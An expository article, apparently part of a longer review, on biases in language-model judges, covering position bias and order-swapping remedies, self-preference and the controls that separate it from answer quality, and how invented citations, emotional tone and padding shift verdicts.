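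How close two answers seem depends partly on the judge. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, whose pairs are harder, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from just under 4% to about 2%. Every JudgeBench pair has one wrong answer, so a judge that can find the mistake has a clear winner, while both answers look plausible to a weaker judge. On MT-Bench, both answers may be good, so even a strong judge may have little reason to prefer either.

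Two answers can be worded almost identically and still differ in quality. For example, "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" differ by one character, but one of them is wrong. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of paired summaries on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average was 0.876 for pairs on which the judges flipped and 0.868 for pairs on which they did not, a negligible difference. Nearly all of the summaries resembled each other, so the comparison had little chance of finding a larger one.

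### Early text, late text and option labels

How close the two answers are helps to explain which verdicts change when the order is swapped, but not which position the judge favours. One proposed cause of that preference is attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier findings that models make the best use of information at the beginning and end of a long prompt, and that attention tends to favour earlier text.

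Shi and colleagues describe methods that remove position bias from open models by changing how the models encode position and attend to earlier text. This is the most direct support for the view that these mechanisms cause the bias. The methods require access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply them to closed models.

A general preference for early or late text cannot fully explain the effect, though, because the favoured position changes with the task. When GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts, it picked the first text in 97% of cases on the reading passages but only 3% on the student essays. Three of the other five judges that Brocai and Becker tested also switched from favouring the first text to favouring the second.

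Zarei and colleagues found that the layout of the prompt can have the same effect. Their judges compared pairs of news summaries in both orders, with the article placed either before or after both summaries. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek V3.1 showed this most strongly. With the article first, it picked the first-placed summary both times on 52% of the pairs and the second-placed summary both times on 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. Judges may match a summary with the source more easily when the two are adjacent, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

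Another proposed cause is a preference for an option label, such as the letter A. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) reports that a judge strongly favoured one of the letters A and B even after the two responses were swapped, and that the favoured letter depended on the feature in question and the wording. Swapping the answers cannot separate this from a preference for a position, because the first answer is labelled A in both orders. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to swap the labels and leave the answers in place.

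The experiment with the news summaries gives some indirect evidence that a fixed preference for one letter cannot explain DeepSeek V3.1's verdicts. The first summary was always A, yet the model favoured A in one layout and B in the other. Labels can still matter in other cases. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) tested a variant of PINE, a method that alters a model's attention so that the order of the options has no effect. Once the options carried letters, the order affected the output again.

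### Why the 2026 figures differ so much

Published figures for current judges range from almost no position bias to changed verdicts on about half of the pairs. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues compared typed decision models with text-writing judges by swapping the answers in 439 pairs. For five text-writing judges from 2026, the swap changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. It changed 37 in 100 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for the older GPT-4o, and about 8 to 24 for the typed decision models. Norman and colleagues, who tested models up to April 2026, measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance from 0.5 and found values between 0.002 and 0.192. In November, Zarei and colleagues reported changed verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs of summaries.

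Much of this disagreement comes from the pairs of answers being judged. The last two studies share two judges, so we can compare their results for the same model.

| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench (%) | Flip rate on JudgeBench (%) | Flip rate on summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7 | 38.0 | 28.0 to 45.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 5.2 | 11.5 | 23.7 to 25.2 |

The range in the last column covers the two prompt layouts. Zarei and colleagues made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, so the candidates differed little in length. All the summaries came from capable models, so the two candidates were also close in quality, and the judge still had to name a winner. These conditions produce many flips. The figures are also higher because none of this study's judges is among the strongest current models.

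Chance accounts for another part of the difference. Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the verdicts that changed on the repeat from the flip rate. Their five current text-writing judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on the repeat, so their plain flip rates would have been higher than the published excess by that amount. The other two studies report plain flip rates. The gap between "at most 6" and a median of 9% on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence about whether one set of judges is more biased than the other.

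Ties also complicate the figures from Norman and colleagues. If a judge must pick a winner, the first answer's win rate cannot differ from 0.5 by more than half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B exceeds this limit, with a difference of 0.192 and a flip rate of 0.189, and so do eight other judges in the study, probably because MT-Bench allows ties. Suppose an unbiased judge declares a tie on 20% of the pairs and splits its other verdicts evenly between the two positions. The first answer then wins 40% of the time, which differs from 0.5 by 0.10 even though the judge has no bias. The published differences may therefore overstate some judges' preference for a position, and the flip rates are safer evidence.

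The way a judge delivers its verdict may also matter. Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed decision models, are retrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the text-writing judges in the study. The researchers count a judge as having a position bias if at least 5 verdicts in 100 change beyond chance. By that rule, both retrained models have a position bias and Qwen does not. The cause could be the retraining, the format of the request, the missing explanation or the way the model outputs its choice, and the study cannot separate them.

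Letting a judge write more before it decides does not reliably reduce flips. Zarei and colleagues had their judges assess the summaries on four criteria, such as informativeness and fluency. They then added a step where the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary. When the judge had to pick a winner, this step reduced flips in only five of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

### A judge can repeat itself and still be biased

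Test-retest reliability is how often a judge repeats its verdict when given the same prompt again. Norman and colleagues report it as a coefficient on which 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, the highest value they measured, but it also had the largest position bias, 0.192.

These results are compatible. Repeating a prompt keeps the answers in the same order, so the order biases the judge in the same direction every time. A judge that always picks the first answer would give the same verdict on every repeat, and the problem would appear only when the answers were swapped.

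The flip rates confirm this without relying on the doubtful formula. Qwen 3 8B flipped on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of the JudgeBench pairs. On JudgeBench, its individual verdicts matched its majority verdict 98.7% of the time, so chance could explain flips on only 2% or 3% of the pairs. The evidence is even clearer for the typed decision model Tev1, which repeated every verdict when Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts again but changed 24 in 100 when they swapped the answers.

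Two judges can also have similar flip rates for different reasons. MiniMax M2.7 flipped on 18.1% of the MT-Bench pairs, almost as often as Qwen. But its distance from 0.5 was only 0.020 and its test-retest reliability was 0.888, so many of its flips were probably random. Asking MiniMax several times in one order and taking the majority verdict would remove some of that noise, but it wouldn't help with Qwen, which would give the same biased verdict each time.

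High repeatability is often a result of the model's settings. Norman and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, where a model nearly always chooses its most probable next word. This removes most of the randomness from the verdict but does not reduce the effect of the order of the answers.

### Judging in both orders

The usual remedy is to ask for a verdict in each order. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. Otherwise, the pair counts as a tie. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation (2026)* uses this rule to compare two dialogue systems on 500 pairs of responses, which takes 1,000 calls to the judge.

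If the judge returns probabilities, the evaluator can average them and usually still get a winner. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, give a formal reason why two orders are enough to separate the judge's view of the answers from its preference for a place. Let *q* be how strongly the judge prefers answer 1 for its content, and *b* the push that an answer gets from standing first. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of picking answer 1 divided by the probability of picking answer 2. In simplified notation, the judge's log-odds are

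*L*₁ = *q* + *b* when answer 1 comes first, and *L*₂ = *q* − *b* when it comes second.

Half the sum of the two log-odds gives *q*, the judge's preference between the answers, and half the difference gives *b*, the effect of position. Suppose a judge gives answer 1 a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second (invented figures). The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so *q* is 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62, a slight preference for answer 1. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would have taken the judge to be 80% sure and could not have known how much of that came from position.

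This calculation assumes that the push is equally strong in both orders. When a judge returns only a letter, the evaluator has to estimate the push from many pairs and assume that it is the same for all of them. That second assumption can fail, because some judges favored one position on reading passages and the other on essays. An estimate from one task may therefore be wrong for another.

A more cautious rule, from *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, takes the lower of the two probabilities for each answer and rescales the results so they add up to 1. An answer then needs support in both positions to be preferred.

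Asking twice doubles the number of calls. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues recorded, 1,000 pairs would cost about $0.08 instead of $0.04 with JEV, and about $14.60 instead of $7.30 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the typed decision models, averaging the two probabilities changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

Some of the benefit of a second call might come simply from having more verdicts. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing six verdicts in one order with three in each order, at the same cost. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three human raters on 60.9% of the questions with one order and 62.5% with both. ChatGPT's agreement rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. Using both orders helped, as expected, but on 80 questions these gains amount to one or two answers for GPT-4 and two or three for ChatGPT.

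An alternative is to shuffle the order of the answers in each pair, as Norman and colleagues did with RewardBench. This adds no calls, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable or show the evaluator how many verdicts depended on the order.

### What to do with the flips

The reported accuracy on mixed pairs can change considerably depending on how evaluators count flips. The judge from the worked example, which can identify the correct answer in 80% of the pairs and picks the first answer in the rest, flips on 20% of the pairs. It scores 90% if a flip counts as half correct and 80% if a flip counts as an error. If the evaluator leaves out the flipped pairs, it scores 100%, because only the pairs it can judge correctly remain.

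Flips between near-equals do less harm when the goal is to rank models or texts. The Bradley-Terry model turns many pairwise verdicts into one strength score per competitor and gives two equally strong competitors an even chance of winning, so flips between them are to be expected. Brocai and Becker found that Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22% of the reading-passage pairs. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of the pairs. Across all judges and both collections, consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted ranking quality much better than overall consistency did.

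That defence doesn't apply to questions of fact. A judge may find two highway numbers equally plausible, but only one is correct, so a flip means the judge was wrong in one of the two orders.

Evaluators can also let the judge itself declare a tie. Without this option, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a 60/40 split between two answers could come from a judge that always has a preference or from one that nearly always considers them equal. But a tie option doesn't necessarily make verdicts more consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added one to their plain prompt, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight cases. GPT-5-mini, for example, completely reversed its choice less often, but on 26% of the pairs it declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. DeepSeek V3.1 declared a tie on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, yet its disagreement rose from 53%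 to 70%, so offering the option had changed its other choices.

When the researchers combined the tie option with the written analysis of each summary, disagreement fell in every case, by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without either measure. However, the judges also gave fewer clear results. They named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of the comparisons, and declared a tie in both orders in more than half.

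### What swapping leaves uncorrected

Averaging over the two orders removes the effect of position on a pair, but it doesn't correct the judge's underlying preference. Yuan and Yuan show this by splitting the expected error of an averaged verdict into the part that comes from orders the evaluator left out and the part that would remain after averaging over every possible order. Two answers have only two orders, so using both reduces the first part to zero but leaves the second unchanged.

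With more than two answers, even the first part is hard to eliminate. The four answers in a RewardBench 2 item have 24 possible orders. A common shortcut is to rotate the list so that each answer appears in each position once. But rotation never reverses the direction in which the answers follow one another, so a judge influenced by which answer comes before another can remain biased. On questions with six options, Yuan and Yuan found that six rotations left 13.5% of the order-related variation in Qwen3.8-27B's averaged output. Six orders chosen to also balance which answers were neighbours and in which direction they followed one another left 5.2%.

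Swapping the answers also doesn't help when a judge prefers one for a wrong reason that has nothing to do with its position. A judge that favours longer answers, or text it wrote itself, will pick the same answer in either order.

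## Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to pick answers written by itself or by a model in the same family. It matters most when developers have a model compare its own answers with a rival's, or choose which of them to use as training data. A high score on an accuracy test does not rule it out. In JudgeBench, for example, the same model wrote both answers in each pair, so a preference for that model's text would not favour either answer.

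### Bias and quality can look the same

A judge that often picks its own answers may have written better ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, its rival answers 50% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the model is right on 45% of the questions, and only the rival is right on 5%, so the model wrote the correct answer in 90% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer. If it judges those pairs perfectly, it picks its own answer 90% of the time without any bias.

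*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real judges. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents on mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks, all with answers a program can check. The models that solved more problems also picked their own answers more often, with a correlation of about 0.8 on each of the three sets, and they were mostly right to do so. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge, picked its own answer in a mixed mathematics pair, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

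The largest published figures for self-preference are hard to interpret because the baseline is unclear. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) collected definitions from five English dictionaries and four language models, then had the same four models judge 8,000 pairs without being told the sources. They report a self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points. For a gap that large, the baseline must be 26.7% or lower, which rules out the 50% expected from guessing. It could be how often the judge picked the opposing definitions or how often the other judges picked that model's definitions.

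The meaning of the 73.3-point figure depends on its baseline. If the baseline is the opposing definitions, a model that wrote much better definitions could reach that figure without any bias. If it is the other three judges, differences in quality largely cancel out, because all four models judged the same definitions. The design therefore allows a fair comparison, but the figure alone does not separate bias from quality. It also cannot show that the self-preference was harmful, because the study's summary mentions no independent record of which definitions were better, and two definitions of a word can both be correct.

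### When the judge's own answer is wrong

A clearer test uses only the pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right, so that picking its own answer is always a mistake. Chen and colleagues measured how often judges made this mistake. They showed each pair in both orders and counted opposite verdicts as a tie. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the knowledge questions. Across all pairs, it picked its own answer only 55% and 52% of the time. On the programming tasks, the larger judges picked their own wrong answers roughly 50% to 75% of the time.

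These figures show that judges are unreliable on questions they got wrong, but the cause could be the difficulty of the questions. A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, where any wrong answer may look convincing to it. To find out whether authorship matters, researchers also need to know how often other judges pick the same wrong answers. Harmful self-preference is how much more often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one than other judges do on the same pairs.

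### How 40% becomes 62%

An invented example shows why the comparison with other judges is necessary. A model judges 100 pairs, each with one of its own answers and one from a rival. Its own answer is correct in 40 of them.

- When its own answer is correct, it picks that answer 95% of the time, which gives it 38 wins.
- When the rival is correct, it picks the rival only 60% of the time. It therefore picks its own wrong answer in 24 of the 60 pairs.

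The model appears to win 62% of the comparisons, although it was right in only 40% of them. In general, if a model is right in a share *p* of the mixed pairs, and the judge picks it with probability *s* when it is right and picks the rival with probability *r* when the rival is right, the apparent win rate is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

The judge's accuracy in this example is 74%, but low accuracy alone would not have made the weaker model win. A judge that is right 80% of the time, whichever model is correct, would give the weaker model 44% of the wins. Errors that are equally common in both directions pull the result towards 50% but not past it. The weaker model wins here because the judge makes 24 errors in its own favour and only two against itself.

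Suppose other judges see the same 100 pairs. They also pick the model's correct answers 95% of the time, but they pick the rival's correct answers 80% of the time, so the model wins 38 + 12 = 50 comparisons. The first judge overstated its own win rate by 22 points. Of these, 10 come from wrong answers that the other judges also picked, and 12 come from its extra preference for its own answers. If the other judges had also picked the rival's correct answers only 60% of the time, the 62% win rate would still be 22 points too high, but there would be no evidence of self-preference.

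### How much is left after a fair comparison?

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) applied a related control to the test from Chen and colleagues and to three other earlier experiments. It kept the judge, the question and the better answer the same, but replaced the judge's own inferior answer with one from another model. If the judge picks the two inferior answers about equally often, its errors come from the difficulty of the question rather than from favouring its own answers.

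The researchers tested 16 models on 37,448 pairs. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4%. These shares differed greatly between judges, and some of the differences appear below.

| Judge | Task | Average probability of picking its own inferior answer (%) | Excess over other models' inferior answers (points) | Own inferior answers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
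| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Knowledge questions | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge questions | 35.5 | 0.3 | 145 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Programming | 25.8 | 10.3 | 45 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 | 59 |

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong mathematics answers an average probability of 54%, but it also gave other models' wrong answers about 34%. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves around a third of its apparent self-preference, although this estimate is based on only 20 problems. The same subtraction leaves no self-preference for most of the other judges on the mathematics problems.

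This control can't rule out that a strong model's wrong answers are more convincing than other models', in which case any judge would pick them more often. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with replacement answers only from models of similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. Comparing different judges on the same answers avoids the problem, but the judges may differ in how well they understand the question. Using both controls would give the strongest evidence.

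Studies also differ on whether larger judges are more biased. In the data from Chen and colleagues, larger models were more likely to pick their own wrong answers, and the trend survived the control. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used independent "gold" judgments to adjust for answer quality and found less overall bias in larger models. Both findings can be true if larger models are wrong less often. For example, a model that is wrong in 10% of mixed pairs and picks its own answer in 70% of those gains 7 percentage points, while a model that is wrong in 40% and picks its own answer in 40% of those gains 16.

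### When the two answers are about equally good

Many questions have no single correct answer, so researchers need another way to tell whether a judge favours its own answer out of bias or because the answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) matched answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 mostly open-ended prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average marks differed by no more than 0.25.

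Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal answers from other models, in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it picked a pre-selected answer in both orders when other models had written the pair. This baseline removes some of the effect of position bias, because a judge that often changes its pick when the order changes will score low on both measures.

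Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in both orders on 74% of the pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 19%, against a baseline of 42%, so it favoured other models' answers. *UDA* (2025) also found that some judges underrate their own answers. On the prompts from Arena-Hard, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above the other judges' ratings.

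A result near zero does not always mean a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B picked its own answer in both orders on 0.7% of the pairs and had a baseline of 0.7%, because it almost never chose the same answer after the order was swapped. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested whether each judge could recognise a clearly better answer. Of the 13 judges that did so at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8 points, and three were in between.

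These results depend heavily on the marks given by GPT-5 and Gemini, which differed by 0.54 points on average for the same answer. That is more than twice the margin that defined equal quality. The conclusions held when the researchers made the margin narrower or wider, but changing the margin cannot correct an error that both models share. If both overrated Claude's answers, Claude could seem biased against itself when it was judging those answers accurately.

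### Does the judge recognise its own text?

One early explanation is that a model rates its own writing higher because it recognises it. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models could often identify their own summaries of news articles, and that models that were better at this showed stronger self-preference. The correlation made recognition a plausible cause, but it did not show that the preferred summaries were worse.

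Roytburg and colleagues repeated this experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using GPT-5 to decide which summary in each pair was better. On two collections of news articles, when the judge's own summary was the worse one, both models were 18 to 23 points less likely to pick it than an equally unsuccessful summary from another model. The original task therefore provides little evidence that judges pick their own worse summaries because they recognise them, although GPT-5's verdicts are an imperfect standard.

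Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested recognition in newer models by having them select sentences instead of writing them. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, 30 times over. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7. No model could recognise its own phrasing, since they all used the same sentences, but their choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

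Without labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points below. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores. After the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that mostly gave one of two adjacent scores, the average self-preference fell to 0.003 points.

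The researchers then told the judges that a selection was either their "own selection" or from "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points compared with the "other" label, and who had actually made the selection had no significant effect. So a judge can favour work it is told is its own, even if it doesn't favour that work when the source is hidden. The judges in this experiment scored story ideas individually rather than comparing pairs of factual answers, and they didn't see the stylistic clues that a judge might normally recognise.

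### Does it prefer predictable text?

A judge could also favour its own answers without recognising them. A language model's own text usually consists of words to which it assigns high probabilities. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges prefer such predictable text whoever wrote it, which would make self-preference one case of a wider bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) points out that a judge might then choose a more familiar answer over a factually better one.

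Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, examined this explanation with four families of open models. Each judge compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts, in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts. The researchers first had to separate a judge's preference for its own family from the quality of that family's answers. In simplified form, the average support that judge *j* gives to answers from family *c* is

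*P*(*j*, *c*) = 0.5 + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*).

Here *b* is how good the family's answers are in general, and *g* is any extra support from this judge. The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families includes both *b* and *g*. Comparing how different judges treat the same family removes *b*, because they are all judging the same answers.

| Family | Support from its own judge (%) | Average support from the other judges (%) | Difference between judges (points) | Difference between families, same judge (points) |
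|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The last column would make Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, although each judge gave its own family 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. Qwen's answers were the strongest overall and Yi's the weakest, which inflated one figure and hid the other. (The differences come from unrounded data, so they may not match the displayed percentages exactly.)

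The remaining preference was closely related to how predictable the answer was to the judge. On average, judges gave each word or word fragment about twice the probability when the answer came from a model in their own family. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of sharing a family fell by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the bias, since an answer may be predictable because it is clear and sensible, which a judge should reward. Testing that would require an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

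### Does it make the same mistake again?

A simpler explanation for a judge picking its own wrong answer is that it is repeating the error that produced the answer. If a model answered "U.S. Highway 70" because it has the road number wrong, it will probably pick that answer again as a judge. It would also pick the answer if another model had written it, so the cause is the error rather than a preference for its own answers.

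The close link between solving and judging supports this explanation. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a judge's accuracy on mixed pairs correlated with its own score at 0.80 on the mathematics problems, 0.71 on the knowledge questions and 0.90 on the programming tasks. The control by Roytburg and colleagues also fits the explanation, because most of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the wrong answers came from other models.

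Repeating a mistake may not be the full explanation, however. Roytburg and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the replacement had the same wrong final answer as the judge's own. If a repeated mistake were the only cause, the judge should have picked both equally often. But the results were similar to those of the main test, though more uncertain. Something else about the judge's own answer, perhaps its reasoning or wording, may have influenced the verdict.

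If judges favour their own wrong answers because they repeat old mistakes, working through the question again should help, although it can also give them a new argument for the same wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, and least often when they were versions trained to reason at length. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, the benefit of step-by-step prompting became inconsistent, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more. The researchers did not retest the models trained for long reasoning. Yang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation first sometimes slightly increased the bias.

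### Do related models share the bias?

Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so a judge may favour answers from related models. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with the preferences of humans and unrelated judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. In nine of 12 combinations of a judge and a related model, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest excess was in GPT-5's preference for answers from the much older GPT-4.

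Judges did not always favour answers from their own model family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7. Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The average excess was 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety, where humans had called most pairs a tie. These figures measure disagreement with human preferences, not with known correct answers. A single annotator labelled each pair, and a reviewer then looked at it.

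Shared errors may be a cause, but models from different families share them too. On average, two judges from the same family agreed only slightly more than two from different families, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 against 0.29. An unrelated judge can therefore accept a wrong answer for the same reason that another model wrote it. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier work by Shashwat Goel and others, who found that judges favour models that behave like them, whether or not they share a developer.

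Training one model on text from another can also create a relationship between them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that were the same model as the one that produced the training text, were descended from it, or belonged to its family. These judges favoured the models trained on that text. A judge may therefore not be independent of the model it is judging, even if the two come from different companies.

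### Which remedies help?

The simplest precaution is to hide who wrote each answer. Chae and colleagues showed that author labels alone can change scores, so removing them prevents that effect. This works only if the judge cannot identify the author from the text, and it does not remove any preference for familiar wording.

Using a judge from another model family should remove the extra support that judges give to related models, which was between 3 and 8 points in the study by Awuni and colleagues. This works only if the judge is unrelated to both of the models it compares, which is difficult to verify when developers don't publish their training data. The judge also needs to be capable enough, because replacing a strong judge with a weak but unrelated one may cause more errors than the self-preference did.

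Feng (2025), in *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, also suggests rewording answers before judging, on reading-comprehension questions where each answer comes with a short justification. Rewording works only if the bias depends on style, the new version keeps the original meaning, and the rewriting does not make the text more familiar to the judge. It cannot help if the judge itself believes the wrong answer. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to questions of this type, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B were no more likely to pick their own wrong answers than those of other models, so there was no excess for rewording to remove. Llama 4 Scout was 6.5 points more likely to pick its own.

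Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won on most of these criteria. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, though most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. The method relies on the judge being able to assess accuracy without being influenced by style. It also counts accuracy as only one vote in five, so a less accurate answer can win, whereas a test of correctness would have to let accuracy decide the result.

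Panels of judges reduce the influence of any one model. In the invented example, averaging the biased judge with three of the others would reduce the 12-point excess to 3 points. This works only if the other judges don't share the preference. Judges on a panel can also make the same mistakes. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, a majority vote of the five best judges did slightly worse than the best judge alone. The evaluator also has to avoid choosing several judges from one competitor's model family.

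Evaluators can also estimate a judge's self-preference and subtract it from the win rates. This assumes that the judges or human ratings used for comparison are neutral, and that the bias is the same across tasks. The second assumption is doubtful, since the self-preference that Mikhailov and colleagues measured was three times as large for overall quality as for safety. Self-preference usually changes whole rankings only a little, but a poor correction could still reverse the order of two models with similar win rates.

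Even an accurate correction for self-preference would leave other errors. In the example, subtracting the 12-point excess lowers the model's apparent win rate from 62% to 50%, but its true share of correct answers is 40%. The remaining 10 points come from errors that the other judges also make, and finding those errors requires checking the answers themselves.

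## Which other features of an answer mislead a judge?

Suppose someone adds a made-up reference to the wrong answer in the highway pair, so that it reads "U.S. Highway 70 (*Atlas of Kentucky Byways*, p. 142)". The answer is still wrong, so if the judge's verdict changes, it changes because of a detail that has no bearing on which road leads to Zilpo Road. Researchers have tested judges this way with invented references, emotional language, extra length, claims about what most people think, and answers in different languages.

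### Changing one feature at a time

The experiment starts with a pair of answers and the judge's verdict on it. The researchers then change one feature that should not matter, keep the correctness of both answers as it was, and ask again. As in the tests of answer order, they also send the original prompt a second time, to allow for random changes. Lukassen and colleagues call the difference between the two results the excess:

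*E* = (share of verdicts that change after the edit) − (share that change when the original prompt is sent again).

Judges change some verdicts even when the prompt is repeated unchanged, and a study that ignores this can find a bias that isn't there. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates of change for six judges from 2024. GPT-4-Turbo changed 14.2% of its verdicts when the answers were labelled with the names of AI models and 14.4% when the prompt stayed the same, so the names had no measurable effect. Claude 3.5 changed 39.0% of its verdicts when claims about majority opinion were added and 8.5% when the prompt stayed the same, a difference of about 30 points.

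The excess slightly understates a feature's effect on an inconsistent judge, because a random change can cancel a change caused by the feature. Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 by chance, and a feature changes 20 in 100. If the two are independent, chance reverses 2 of those 20 changes and changes 8 of the other 80 verdicts. Researchers count 26 changes, subtract the 10 expected by chance, and get an excess of 16 instead of 20. In general, if the feature changes a share *q* of the verdicts and chance changes a share *r*, the excess is *q*(1 − 2*r*).

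### CALM and the tests of October 2026

Ye and colleagues built a collection of such tests called CALM, short for Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases. It covers twelve biases and mainly uses two sets of pairs. The fact-related set contains mathematics and science questions. The alignment set contains user requests, from programming to role play, each with one answer listed as preferred in a training dataset and one listed as rejected.

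Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of the twelve tests on eight typed decision models and seven text-writing judges. The other three tests concern a judge's own reasoning or answers, and typed decision models don't write either. CALM had already tested two of the text-writing judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the other five were 2026 models. Each judge received 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 edited prompts once.

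CALM's released pairs always show the better answer first, so the researchers shuffled the order. Most of the invented citations in the released data belonged to other questions, so they had GPT-4-Turbo write new ones. They also included three new tests, two of which added citations and padding to the better answer.

The table gives the lowest and highest excess in each group, in changed verdicts per 100. "Better" and "worse" refer to the labels in the data.

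| Change to the prompt | Eight typed decision models | Five text-writing judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 24 to 39 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 8 to 38 | 26 to 35 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 8 to 18 | 9 to 32 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 3 to 27 | 1 to 6 |
| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 2 to 21 | 1 to 6 |
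| Padding on the better answer | 2 to 14 | 10 to 19 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0 to 10 | 0 to 3 |
| Note about what one assistant likes to eat | 1 to 6 | 1 to 7 |

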